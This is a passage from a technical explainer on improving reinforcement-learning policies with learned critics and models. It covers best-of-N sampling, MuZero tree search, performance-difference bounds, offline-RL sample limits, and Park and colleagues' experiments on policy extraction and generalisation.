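An agent can also change its policy's weights as it encounters new states. In the *test-time training* of Park and colleagues, the policy takes further gradient steps on a mixture of the original dataset and the states from current runs, to maximise

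Q(s, μ(s)) − β · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here μ(s) is the policy's average action, π₀ is the policy as it was before deployment, and β sets the penalty for departing from π₀. The critic doesn't change.

At the junction with three separate actions, one gradient step of size 1 without the penalty raises the policy's value from 1.20 to 1.29, and three steps raise it to 1.53. A single exponential reweighting raises it about as much as the three steps, because an ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's current probability. Gradient steps change the weights, so the improvement remains when the robot reaches a similar junction later. They may also change its behaviour in states where it was already doing well, so the penalty is needed.

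Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, train on stored data instead of the states from current runs. Their agent has to reach a given goal, such as a position in a maze. Every K actions, it restores its original weights and searches its training data for stretches that begin near its current state. It scores each stretch by the rewards along the way plus the critic's estimate for the last state, then takes a few gradient steps on the highest-scoring stretches before acting again. Restoring the weights keeps the policy from drifting further with each update. The added compute grows with the number of gradient steps and how often the agent repeats the procedure. A gradient step takes at least as much compute as two runs of the policy, so 50 gradient steps after every 100 actions would add about one run per action, plus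 the search through the data.

### Looking ahead with a model

A *model* predicts the next state and reward for any action, so an agent can use it to try out actions before choosing one. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, uses the rules of the game as its model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which learns its model. One network turns the current observation into a list of numbers. A second takes a list and an action and predicts the reward and the next list. A third takes a list and gives the policy's probabilities and a state value. The model only has to predict the rewards, values and policies that the search needs, not what the board or screen will look like.

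The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds up a tree of imagined states through many simulations, each with three stages:

1. Selection. From the current state, follow the action with the highest score, Q(s, a) + c · π(a|s) · √n / (1 + n(a)), and repeat this in each state until an action leads out of the tree. Here n(a) is how often the search has tried the action in that state, n is the total for all actions there, and c is a constant.
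2. Expansion. Use the model to predict the reward and the new state, add that state to the tree and compute its learned value.
3. Backup. For every action on the path, add up the discounted rewards that followed and the discounted value of the new state. The action's Q is the average of these totals over all simulations that included it.

After the search, the agent chooses an action with a probability that depends on how often the search visited that action. MuZero uses 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation runs the model at most once and the network that supplies values and probabilities at most once.

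The policy affects the search through the second term of the score, which favours actions that are probable but have few visits. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the shares of visits approximate the distribution that maximises expected value minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the policy. The penalty's weight falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations. Suppose the search at the junction keeps estimating the actions' values as 1, 2 and 0. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and c set to about 1.25, as in MuZero, the formula gives going straight on about 81 per cent of the visits after 50 simulations and 94 per cent after 800. An action drawn in proportion to the visits would then be worth 1.79 or 1.94 on average.

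Search can also change the values themselves. Suppose a left turn leads to a second junction where the policy earns 1 on average, although one action there is worth 3. The critic's value of 1 for the left turn is correct, because the policy usually doesn't choose that action. But the search visits the second junction, finds the better action and tries it increasingly often. With no discounting, the search's estimate for the left turn rises towards 3, and the robot turns left.

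A search cannot try every action when actions are continuous. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) describes two extensions of MuZero that search only some of them. Sampled MuZero draws a small set of candidates from the policy and searches only those. Gumbel MuZero, which is meant for small numbers of simulations, picks its candidates by adding random noise to the policy's log-probabilities. It then divides its simulations among the candidates in rounds and drops the weaker half after each round.

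### What re-reading a critic cannot add

Greedy action selection, best-of-N, reweighting, OPEX and QGF all rely on a fixed critic's estimates. More computation brings them closer to the action with the highest estimate, but it cannot reveal errors in that estimate. These methods can help when the critic has learned something that the policy has not. The same holds for Park and colleagues' test-time training, in which the agent visits new states but the critic does not learn from the rewards there.

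With a model, an agent can also predict where its actions lead. At the first junction, a method that uses only the values 1, 2 and 0 can't find the action worth 3 beyond the left turn. Oren and colleagues prove a more general result for an agent that has an exact model of some set of states and uses the exact values of its policy whenever a plan leaves that set. The agent's best plan is worth at least as much as taking the greedy action once and then following the policy. Their result doesn't cover errors in the model or the values.

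Oren and colleagues also treat stored transitions as an implicit model, since they also record where actions led. Bagatella and colleagues' method uses only the original training set, but it can recover details about the current state and goal that the policy network did not retain.

An agent with a model can also use it between decisions to improve its policy or critic, which is called *background planning*. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), decision-time planning has an advantage in unexpected situations if the model is accurate. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two in tasks that need fast responses. The classical form of decision-time planning did worse than background planning, but modern versions did as well or better, including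 when the agent moved to a new task.

Real trials can reveal errors in both the critic and the model. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, have robots attempt a batch of tasks and then train the critic on the rewards. The best-of-N version keeps the policy frozen, but its choices can improve after each batch because the critic has new data.

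### Copying improved actions into the policy

An agent that has found a better action can train its policy to choose that action next time without the extra computation. Kong and colleagues use supervised learning to train the policy network π to match the reweighted probabilities π′, minimising KL(π′ ‖ π) in the states that the agent visits while using π′. This trains the probabilities of all actions in a state at once, whereas a sampled policy gradient learns from one action at a time.

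If the robot's new policy copies its best-of-4 choices perfectly, a single draw from that policy is worth 1.76. Applying best-of-4 to the new policy is then the same as applying best-of-16 to the original one, and is worth 1.997. But the critic's values assume that the robot follows its old policy after the first action. Those values may change when its later behaviour does, so many algorithms alternate between updating the policy and retraining the critic.

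*Digi-Q* (2025), a method for agents that operate devices, copies the best of N actions only if its advantage is positive. If the robot sampled one left turn and one right turn, it would learn from neither, because both are worse than its average. *Policy Agnostic RL* (Mark, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combines two of the earlier methods. It ranks several actions with the critic, improves them with gradient steps and trains the policy to imitate the result. The policy can be of almost any type, because the critic's gradient changes only the action and never passes through the policy network.

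*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains that each tree search returns an action to take and training targets for the policy and the value network. MuZero's policy learns to match the search's visit counts, and the improved policy then guides the next search. A policy trained this way also inherits the search's exploration. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a chess network that spreads its probability over several reasonable moves because the searches it learned from did the same.

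Other methods use the critic while training the policy. Advantage-weighted regression imitates the actions in a dataset but gives more weight to those with high advantages. Park and colleagues compare it with an objective that trains the policy to choose actions the critic values highly, with an added term that rewards similarity to the data. This objective can take the policy beyond the recorded actions, whereas advantage-weighted regression only chooses among them or blends them.

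A trained policy needs no critic at decision time, but its actions in an unseen state depend on how well its network generalises. An agent that still has its critic can use it to compute a new improvement in that state. In reinforcement sampling, the robot uses the reweighted probabilities both to draw its next action and to train its policy.

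## What theorems say about acting on approximate values

The calculations at the junction assumed that the critic had learned all three action values exactly. Learned values contain errors, and an agent that acts on them can do worse than if it had followed its policy. Several theorems bound how much worse it can do, but their assumptions often fail in unseen states.

### The performance difference lemma

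Suppose a robot replaces its old policy with a new one. To find out how much it gains, let it use the new policy for the first k steps of a run and the old policy from then on. With k = 0 it earns the old policy's return, and as k grows its return approaches that of the new policy. Raising k by one changes a single decision, k steps into the run. The new policy now makes that decision, and the old policy still makes all the later ones. On average, this changes the return from that point on by the old policy's advantage for the new action, since that is what an advantage measures. Discounting multiplies the change by γᵏ. Adding up the changes for every k gives the *performance difference lemma*:

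V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

V and V′ are the state values of the old and new policies, A is the old policy's advantage, and E is an average over runs of the new policy. The right-hand side also equals 1/(1 − γ) times the weighted average of A over the states the new policy visits, where a visit at step t has weight proportional to γᵗ.

We can check the lemma on the corridor robot, whose old policy chooses each step by coin flip and whose new policy always steps right. Under the old policy, a step right has an advantage of 0.17 in cell 1, 0.225 in cell 2 and 0.33 in cell 3. From cell 1, the lemma gives a gain of 0.17 + 0.9 × 0.225 + 0.81 × 0.33 = 0.64. This matches the difference between the new policy's return of 0.81 and the old policy's return of 0.17.

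The new policy is therefore better if its average advantage is positive over the states that it goes on to visit, but a positive average over the states that the old policy visited is not enough. In the earlier example of the fork with two rooms, suppose the left dock gives a reward of 0.6 and the right dock gives 1. The old policy turns left 99 times in 100 and always docks, for a return of 0.54. The new policy always turns right and then leaves by the exit, because the critic is wrong about a room that the robot has seldom entered. The right turn has an advantage of 0.36 and the exit has an advantage of −1. The sum of discounted advantages is 0.36 − 0.009 = 0.35 when weighted by the old policy's visits, because that policy rarely reaches the room with the exit. Weighting by the new policy's visits changes the sum to 0.36 − 0.9 = −0.54, which means that the robot's return falls to 0.

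An agent can estimate the first of these sums from its existing data, but the second depends on where the new policy will take it. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a positive average on the old policy's states does guarantee an improvement if the change is small enough. In each state, their agent follows the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. The gain is then at least

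α/(1 − γ) · [ Ā − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

where Ā is the new policy's average advantage over the old policy's visits, and m is the size of its largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. At the fork, this guarantees a gain only if α is below 0.2 per cent. In fact, any α up to about 39 per cent helps, and α = 20 per cent raises the return from 0.54 to 0.58. An agent that takes the greedy action at every step has α = 1, where the bound offers the least protection.

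The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* list two more versions of the lemma, one for the same policy in two environments and one for different policies in different environments. These are useful when an agent plans with a learned model, because the model is in effect a slightly different environment from the real one.

### The cost of acting greedily

Suppose the critic's estimate Q̂(s, a) is within ε of the old policy's true value Q(s, a) for every action in every state. Let g be the greedy action and b any other action. Then

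Q(s, g) ≥ Q̂(s, g) − ε ≥ Q̂(s, b) − ε ≥ Q(s, b) − 2ε

The greedy action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, and its advantage is at least −2ε. A robot that acts greedily once and then returns to its old policy loses at most 2ε. If it acts greedily at every step, the lemma adds up the losses, and the robot can lose up to

2ε / (1 − γ)

The bound is 20ε when γ = 0.9 and 200ε when γ = 0.99. If γ = 0.99 and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100. An error of 0.5, which is half a per cent of that range, makes the bound 100, and no policy can lose more than that anyway.

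The worst case can happen. Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons at every step, forever, with γ = 0.99. The green button gives a reward of 0.02 and the red one gives nothing. The old policy always presses green, for a return of 2. Pressing red once and then going back to green lowers the return by only 0.02, so a critic that underestimates green by 0.01 and overestimates red by 0.01 gives them equal values. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of red at every step, it loses the full return of 2, which is 200 times the critic's error.

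Similar bounds apply to other kinds of approximation. Kakade and Langford quote a limit of 2γε/(1 − γ) for an agent that has approximate state values instead of action values. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's return is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the optimum, where ε is now the critic's largest error relative to the optimal values.

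All of these bounds use the largest error in any state, including states absent from the data. The lemma allows a tighter estimate because it weights each error by the time the new policy spends in that state. Suppose γ = 0.99, and the critic is exact in familiar states but wrong by up to 0.1 in unseen ones. If the greedy robot spends 5 per cent of its discounted time in unseen states, it can lose at most 1, while the general bound would allow a loss of 20. But that share can't be determined from the old data, and an overrated action may lead straight into the states where the critic is least reliable.

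### The gap between actions

The *action gap* in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If the gap is larger than 2ε, the greedy choice is correct, because the estimate for the best action is at most ε too low and the estimate for any other is at most ε too high. At the junction the gap is 1, so errors below 0.5 don't change the greedy choice.

If the gap is smaller than 2ε, the agent may choose the wrong action, but choosing the second-best action once loses at most the gap in value. The loss becomes large when the agent repeats such mistakes, as the robot with two buttons does.

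Gaps tend to be small when γ is close to 1. In cell 2 of the corridor, the gap between the optimal values is γ − γ³, which falls from 0.17 for γ = 0.9 to 0.02 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, the critic must therefore be accurate to within about 0.01, even though the values are close to 1. A robot that makes decisions more often has the same problem, because each decision then affects less of its return.

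Since only the order of the actions matters, we can subtract any constant from all the estimates in a state before measuring ε, and the constant can differ between states. A critic is therefore safe to act on even if its estimate of how well the robot is doing is wrong, as long as its estimates of the differences between actions are correct.

### Looking ahead with a correct model

An agent with a model can correct some of the critic's errors before it chooses. In a *backup*, it replaces an action's estimate with the immediate reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, a backup for every state and action multiplies the gap between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. Optimal values stay the same under a backup, so the largest error relative to them shrinks by the same factor. An agent that searches n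 steps ahead before using the critic in effect performs n backups, and its return is at most

2γⁿε / (1 − γ)

below the optimum. With γ = 0.9, looking ten steps ahead cuts the bound to 35 per cent of its original size. With γ = 0.99, ten steps leave 90 per cent of it, and halving it takes 69 steps. An exhaustive search over 69 steps with two actions would compare about 6 × 10²⁰ plans. Practical searches examine only a tiny selection, so they don't inherit this guarantee.

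Lookahead is especially useful when an environment has simple rules but complicated values. Suppose the state is a number x between 0 and 1. At each step the environment doubles x and drops the whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. After ten steps, the agent receives 1 if x is at least 0.5 and nothing otherwise. At the start, it can take a guaranteed 0.5 instead of playing. Two straight lines describe how x changes at each step. But the value of playing switches between 0 and 1 each time the starting number increases by 1/2,048, so a critic or a policy network would have to learn 2,047 switches. An agent with the correct rules can calculate the ten steps instead, but it needs to know x very precisely, because any error in x also doubles at each step.

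Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such cases exist even when the state is a single number. The dynamics of their environment consist of a few straight-line pieces, but the number of pieces in the optimal policy and its action values grows exponentially with the horizon. The policy is as hard to represent as the critic in this case, so replacing one with the other would not help.

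A small change to the example makes the values much harder to represent than the policy. Suppose the agent has to play, but first presses one of two buttons, and pressing the red one adds 0.1 to the return. The optimal policy is to press red in every state. The action values still have all 2,047 switches, because the outcome of the game affects the values of both buttons equally. A critic that rates red at 0.6 and the other button at 0.5 in every state has an error of 0.5 everywhere, but its greedy action is still optimal. The bound of 2ε is ten times the action gap, so it is too loose to show this. Values are harder to learn than a policy when the return depends on details that don't affect which action is best. Values and policies are both harder to learn than the dynamics when small differences between states grow over many steps.

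Lookahead doesn't always make training more reliable. *Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) reviews a result showing that when an agent looks several steps ahead and fits its values by least squares, the estimates can diverge unless it looks further ahead than a threshold that depends on the problem.

### One overrated action

Suppose the critic at the junction still correctly rates a left turn at 1 and going straight on at 2, but rates a right turn at 2.5 when its true value is 0. The policy's probabilities for these actions are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares the true value of each method's choice with the critic's prediction.

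| Method | True value | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone (best-of-1) | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| Best-of-2 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.18 | 2.04 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| Exponential reweighting, strength 1 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Sign rule, η = 1 | 1.42 | 1.94 |
| Greedy action | 0 | 2.50 |

Two draws help a little, because they raise the probability of going straight on from 30 to 45 per cent and the right turn appears in only 19 per cent of pairs. With 16 draws, a right turn appears 81 per cent of the time, and the robot takes it whenever it appears. The critic's prediction keeps rising with N even as the true value falls, so an engineer can't use the prediction alone to decide when to stop increasing N.

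Exponential reweighting ends up almost where it started, because the overrated action has the largest estimated advantage and receives the largest boost. The sign rule does better because it multiplies the probabilities of going straight on and turning right by the same factor, which preserves the policy's three-to-one preference for going straight on. If the policy had preferred right turns, the sign rule would have made matters worse.

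Choosing the action with the highest estimate causes overestimation even if the critic is unbiased. Suppose several actions are all worth 0, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.56 with two actions, 1.03 with four and 1.77 with 16, although the selected action is still worth 0.

If the agent also trains its critic on such maxima, the error can build up. Suppose each maximum adds an upward error of b and every update passes the accumulated error on to the preceding state. The total then approaches γb/(1 − γ), or 99b for γ = 0.99. *Double Q-learning* counters this by using one critic to pick the action and another to rate it. Eshwar and colleagues note that this markedly reduces overestimation in practice, but rigorous guarantees for critics that generalise between states are still an open question.

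In offline learning, the agent can limit how far the maximum reaches beyond the data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that, for sufficiently smooth critics, a small update for a recorded action also moves the estimates for nearby actions roughly towards their proper targets. The discrepancy grows with the distance between the actions. Their training target mixes two maxima, one over actions within a distance δ of the recorded ones, with weight λ, and one over the recorded actions only, with weight 1 − λ. Even if the critic generalises badly to the nearby actions, this raises the estimates for recorded actions by at most

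λδKγ / (1 − γ)

compared with training on recorded actions alone. K is the most that the critic's estimate can change per unit of distance between actions. With K = 1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 9.9 for λ = 1 and about 2.5 for λ = 0.25. The analysis covers unseen actions in recorded states and leaves out unseen states.

Eshwar and colleagues instead train the critic to stay below the true values. In each round, their method looks for estimates as far as possible from the previous ones, without lowering any estimate or letting any exceed the reward plus the discounted estimate for the current policy's next action. They prove that such estimates never exceed the policy's true values. A robot that picks the action with the highest estimate, say 1.6, is then guaranteed a value of at least 1.6. The policy may still get worse from one round to the next, but its value can't drop below the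 rising estimates.

This guarantee requires the conditions to hold for every state and action. The practical version adds penalties to the training loss when sampled transitions violate the conditions, so it can't enforce them in states that never appear in the data. In tests on classical control tasks such as balancing a pole, its estimates stayed below the true values, and the agents matched or beat the baselines.

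### How much data an accurate critic needs

The bounds so far take ε as given, but a large, varied dataset and a suitable network do not guarantee that it is small. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* for a setting where each state and action has a list of d numbers, called features, and the action values of every policy are weighted sums of those features. Even when the dataset covers the features as evenly as possible, estimating the value of a policy over H steps can require a number of samples proportional to (d/2)ᴴ.

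In their example, suppose d = 8 and H = 20. Each step has four ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which doesn't. The features make the special state worth twice as much as one particular action in an ordinary state. That action leads to the special state of the next step, so the values double with every step back from the end. A critic trained backwards from the last step also doubles its errors at each step, which multiplies them by about a million in total. In the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of 1 or −1 at random. To tell whether the special starting state is worth 0 or 1, the agent has to distinguish a fair coin from one with a bias of about one in a million, which takes on the order of a trillion samples.

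Here the agent starts in the unseen state or reaches it through its actions. The critic generalises to that state in the sense that the correct weights would give the correct value, but it turns tiny errors in familiar states into large errors in the unseen one. The same difficulty affects decisions, because an agent choosing between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering this environment has to estimate the value of entering.

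Supervised learning with the same features and coverage needs only a moderate number of samples, because it doesn't build one estimate on another. Wang and colleagues describe two conditions, either of which also makes offline learning feasible. One is that the states and actions the policy leads to are close enough to the data that errors grow little at each step. The other is that the critic is flexible enough to represent not just the true values but also the result of a backup on any of its own estimates. An agent that can try out its policy and record the returns avoids the problem, but this is no longer offline learning.

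Even data that covers the states well, with no special state missing, is not enough in general to solve the problem, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. They measure coverage by *concentrability*, the largest ratio between the probability that some policy reaches a state and action at a given step and that pair's share of the data. In their example, this ratio is at most 16, there are two actions, and the agent only has to decide which of two candidate value functions is right. The agent still needs a number of samples proportional to at least the cube root of the number of states. This minimum grows tenfold when the number of states grows a thousandfold, and it has no upper limit.

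The difficulty comes from data about states that no policy can reach. This data creates misleading correlations with the reachable states, and the agent can't tell the two kinds of state apart. Foster and colleagues also prove a version of the result for data that real policies collected, where the required number of samples grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

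A large action gap doesn't remove these obstacles. The first of Foster and colleagues' examples has a constant gap, and *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves a similar limit for agents that collect their own data. With a large gap, a critic can rank the actions correctly despite small errors, but getting the errors that small may take an impractical amount of data.

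Complete runs can be much more informative than separate transitions. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, assume that the dataset consists of complete runs, that it has good concentrability, and that the action values of every policy are weighted sums of known features. To find a policy within ε of the optimum, it is then enough to have a number of runs proportional to

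C³H⁷d³ / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, where C is the concentrability. Estimating the value of a given policy takes C⁵ instead of C³, and the learner must also know the policy that collected the data. Complete runs help because they record how states and actions at different steps depend on each other, which separate transitions hide.

These guarantees show that learning is feasible in principle, but they are less useful as a practical guide. With C, H and d all equal to 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 10¹³ runs before constant factors. The guarantees also depend on the linear features, because for general critics efficient learning remains impossible even from complete runs with good coverage.

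Good concentrability means that the data-collecting policy visits every state that any policy can reach, in reasonable proportion. A finite dataset may lack a particular camera image but contains others from the same distribution. The positive results therefore concern the easiest kind of unseen state, a new sample from a distribution that the data cover. We can't infer from them how a critic will behave in a building absent from the data.

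### Trusting uncertain estimates less

An agent that knows which of its estimates are unreliable can rely on them less. The reweighting rule of Oren and colleagues, described in the last section, multiplies each estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²). Before consulting the critic, the agent assumes that the true advantage is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the critic adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance σ². Under these assumptions, the reweighted estimate is the average true advantage given the critic's estimate. If the error variance is three times τ², the rule multiplies the estimate by one quarter.

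At the junction, the overrated right turn has an estimated advantage of 1.05. If the agent knows that σ² is three times τ² for this action, and treats the other advantages as certain, it shrinks the estimate to 0.26. Exponential reweighting at strength 1 then gives a choice worth 1.38, compared with 1.20 without shrinkage. If the agent ignores the estimate, the choice is worth 1.42. The shrinkage factor is never negative, so the rule can reduce a wrong advantage but can't reverse its sign.

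Oren and colleagues first tested the rule in 20 grid mazes, where they added exactly the kind of noise it assumes and told the agent the variances. The rule outperformed all the alternatives. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the uncertainty, a common form of pessimism, did not help. They then replaced exact evaluation with a single backup, which made the estimates biased as well as noisy. The rule still did best, but by a smaller margin, and its lead no longer grew clearly with the noise.

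In 9 × 9 Go, they used the rule inside a tree search and reduced σ² as the search tried a move more often. After training, the agent was 108 Elo points stronger than the baseline, an expected score of about 65 per cent. When they added a critic that rates each move separately, the lead grew to 277 points, or about 83 per cent. The baseline became weaker with this critic, whose estimates had a larger error variance than the state-value estimates. When all the agents used the same trained networks, the rule with this critic was the strongest at every search budget in both Go and chess. Without the critic, the rule did not match the baseline at the smallest budgets.

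In continuous control, Oren and colleagues estimated σ² from the disagreement between two critics. Their rule improved average performance across ten simulated tasks with online learning. They also added it to ReBRAC, an offline method that penalises its policy for departing from the recorded actions, and the results varied by task.

| Simulated robot | ReBRAC | ReBRAC with the rule |
|---|---|---|
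| Half-cheetah | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| Hopper | 88.2 | 87.0 |
| Walker | 78.8 | 84.7 |
| Ant | 17.1 | 40.2 |

Most of the average gain comes from the ant. Oren and colleagues also tuned the rule's two extra settings for these tasks but kept ReBRAC's existing settings. However, a single pair of values for the two extra settings worked about as well as separate ones.

The assumption of unbiased errors is doubtful in unseen states. Oren and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect truly unbiased estimates in most practical settings. They examined the critic's errors in 8,192 Go positions and found a roughly normal distribution with heavier tails, so large errors were more common than the rule assumes. They didn't know the true values of these positions, so they compared each estimate with the network's state value one move later. This comparison would miss any error that the two estimates share.

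The same problem affects the estimate of σ² from two critics. In an unfamiliar state, a network's errors may have a common cause, such as a misleading resemblance to a familiar state, and then they may not average to zero. Two critics trained on the same data may share these errors and agree on a value that is far too high. The agent would then treat that value as reliable, and at the junction it would again make a choice worth 1.20.

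## Experiments that separate policy errors from value errors

When a robot drives into a wall, its critic may have overrated that action, or the critic may have been accurate and the policy made poor use of it. The crash alone isn't enough to tell which. Offline agents can in principle learn from mediocre data, yet in practice engineers often do better by collecting more expert data and training a policy to imitate it. The reason was unclear, but researchers mostly blamed the critic, because temporal-difference learning with neural networks is often unstable. In 2024 Park and colleagues tested that assumption.

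Park and colleagues suspected three weaknesses: the critic may be inaccurate, policy extraction may fail to capture what the critic has learned, or the policy may perform well in familiar states but badly in those it encounters after training. An agent with none of these weaknesses would act optimally, so at least one of them must cause any shortfall.

### Separate data for the critic and the policy

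In many offline algorithms the critic and the policy train together, and an error in one affects the other. Park and colleagues used only methods that train the critic without involving the policy, so they could vary the amount of data for each separately. They recorded the scores in a *data-scaling matrix*, in which the amount of critic data varies by column and the amount of policy data varies by row. The critic is what limits performance if the scores change mainly from column to column, and the policy is if they change mainly from row to row.

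The matrices cover eight simulated environments, including mazes for a four-legged robot, running tasks and robot-arm tasks. Park and colleagues trained the critics with SARSA, IQL or contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish the states that followed an action from states picked at random. They extracted policies from each critic by three methods: advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a weighted form of behaviour cloning; deep deterministic policy gradient plus behaviour cloning (DDPG+BC), which trains the policy to follow the critic's gradient while staying close to the data; and best-of-N with a cloned policy. They ran each combination eight times and tuned the extraction method for every cell, which took 15,488 runs in all.

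The table shows the corners of the matrices for a two-legged walker with an IQL critic. Exploratory policies that were not directed at any task collected the walker's data.

| Transitions for the critic | Transitions for the policy | AWR | Best-of-N | DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 0.1 million | 76 | 75 | 76 |
| 0.1 million | 10 million | 96 | 89 | 97 |
| 10 million | 0.1 million | 86 | 96 | 180 |
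| 10 million | 10 million | 191 | 368 | 425 |

In the last row, all the policies had equally good critics, but DDPG+BC scored more than twice as high as AWR. With a poor critic, the choice of method made almost no difference. DDPG+BC gained far more from extra critic data than from extra policy data, so the critic still limited performance in this task.

Averaged over whole matrices, DDPG+BC scored higher than AWR in 13 of the 16 combinations of environment and critic. Both methods scored zero in one combination. AWR led by one point in another, and by 23 to 20 in the last, a robot arm controlled from camera images. Best-of-N usually came second.

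Changing the extraction method often mattered more than changing how the critic learned. For the walker, replacing AWR with DDPG+BC roughly doubled the average score with either critic, while replacing SARSA with IQL changed it by no more than five points. But in one of the mazes, where the agent received a reward only at the end of a long route, every agent with a SARSA critic scored zero. With an IQL critic and a DDPG+BC policy trained on a million transitions, the score rose from 0 to 43 as the critic's data grew from 100,000 to a million transitions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this maze is an exception.

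They give three reasons for AWR's weakness. First, it can only copy or blend recorded actions. Second, its weights grow exponentially with the advantage, so a single transition with weight e¹⁰ counts as much as nearly 3,000 with weight e², and the policy in effect learns from few examples and overfits. Third, the weights are always positive, so if every state in the dataset is unique, a large network can memorise the recorded action in each one, good or bad, and AWR reduces to behaviour cloning.

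DDPG+BC can do badly when the penalty for departing from the data is too weak, as the matrices show for a maze where the robot has to reach a given goal. With a penalty weight of 1, the agent scored 48 with just 0.1 million transitions for each network, against 22 for AWR. When Park and colleagues cut the weight to 0.1, no combination of data sizes scored above 14, even with 10 million transitions for each network. The most likely explanation is that the critic's values were misleading for actions far from the data, and the policy chose those actions because of them.

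Later work has disputed the ranking of extraction methods. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) found that choosing among sampled actions clearly beat training the policy on the critic when robots kept adding their own experience to the dataset. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reached a similar conclusion for goal-reaching tasks with fixed data. The type of policy may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues used policies that spread their actions around a single average, while *Decoupling Policy Extraction* sampled from a flow policy, which can produce several distinct good actions.

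### Errors in the states the agent reaches

To study generalisation, Park and colleagues compared the policy's actions with those of an expert. They calculated the average squared distance between the two in three sets of states:

- the training error uses states in the training data;
- the held-out error uses states from the 5 per cent of recorded runs that they had set aside;
- the visited-state error uses states that the agent reaches when it acts.

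The held-out states are new samples from the training distribution. The visited states may include some the agent has drifted into, but they belong to the same environment and task, so the experiment doesn't test new levels.

Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six tasks, then continued training them online. The tasks were two mazes, a kitchen task, and three in which a robot hand manipulated a pen, a hammer or a door. In many of the tasks, online training reduced the visited-state error but left the training and held-out errors flat. The visited-state error was also the best predictor of the agent's score.

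Park and colleagues conclude that current offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can in states like those in the data, and that performance often depends on what the policy does in other states. Researchers had mostly worked on actions whose values were overestimated in familiar states, and these results suggested that they should pay more attention to unfamiliar states.

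The visited-state error is harder to interpret than the other two because the set of states it covers changes during training. Suppose a robot turns too early, ends up facing a wall and behaves badly there. If online training corrects the early turn, the robot no longer reaches the wall, so its visited-state error falls even if it would still behave just as badly there. The early turn may have happened in a familiar state, but correcting that one decision would hardly change the training or held-out error, because each is an average over a large dataset. So even if both of those errors stay flat, the policy may still have had something to learn in familiar states.

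Park and colleagues point out that distance from an expert's action is also only a proxy for decision quality. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left and the robot passes it equally well on the right, the robot's error is large even though its decision is just as good. The expert may also be imperfect. Park and colleagues suggest that future work could instead use the optimal value of the policy's chosen action, which would measure how much each mistake hurts performance. They still found a strong correlation between the visited-state error and performance.

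The conclusions about policy extraction apply only to continuous actions. With a small set of discrete actions, an agent needs no separate policy, and DDPG+BC has no straightforward equivalent because there is no gradient with respect to the action.

### Broader data and improvement during a run

If unfamiliar states are the problem, one remedy is to collect data from more states. Park and colleagues collected datasets from expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. Noise makes the recorded actions worse but takes the robot into more states. In a maze and in the pen task, agents generally performed better with the noisier data. Park and colleagues therefore advise engineers to prioritise coverage over expert quality, particularly around the states that a good policy is likely to visit. The extraction method still mattered, since in the maze with little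 data, DDPG+BC could benefit from a better critic but AWR largely could not.

The other remedy is to use the critic in the states the agent reaches. Park and colleagues tested OPEX, which moves each action along the critic's gradient, and test-time training, which updates the policy during deployment. They compared both with an ordinary IQL agent and with best-of-16 on eight tasks, with eight runs each. Both methods outperformed the IQL agent and best-of-16 in many but not all of the tasks, often by wide margins.

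The step size β for OPEX differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | β for OPEX |
|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.0003 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.03 |
| Walker, data from a partly trained policy | 0.1 |
| Mazes | 0.3 |
| Walker and cheetah, exploratory data | 1 |

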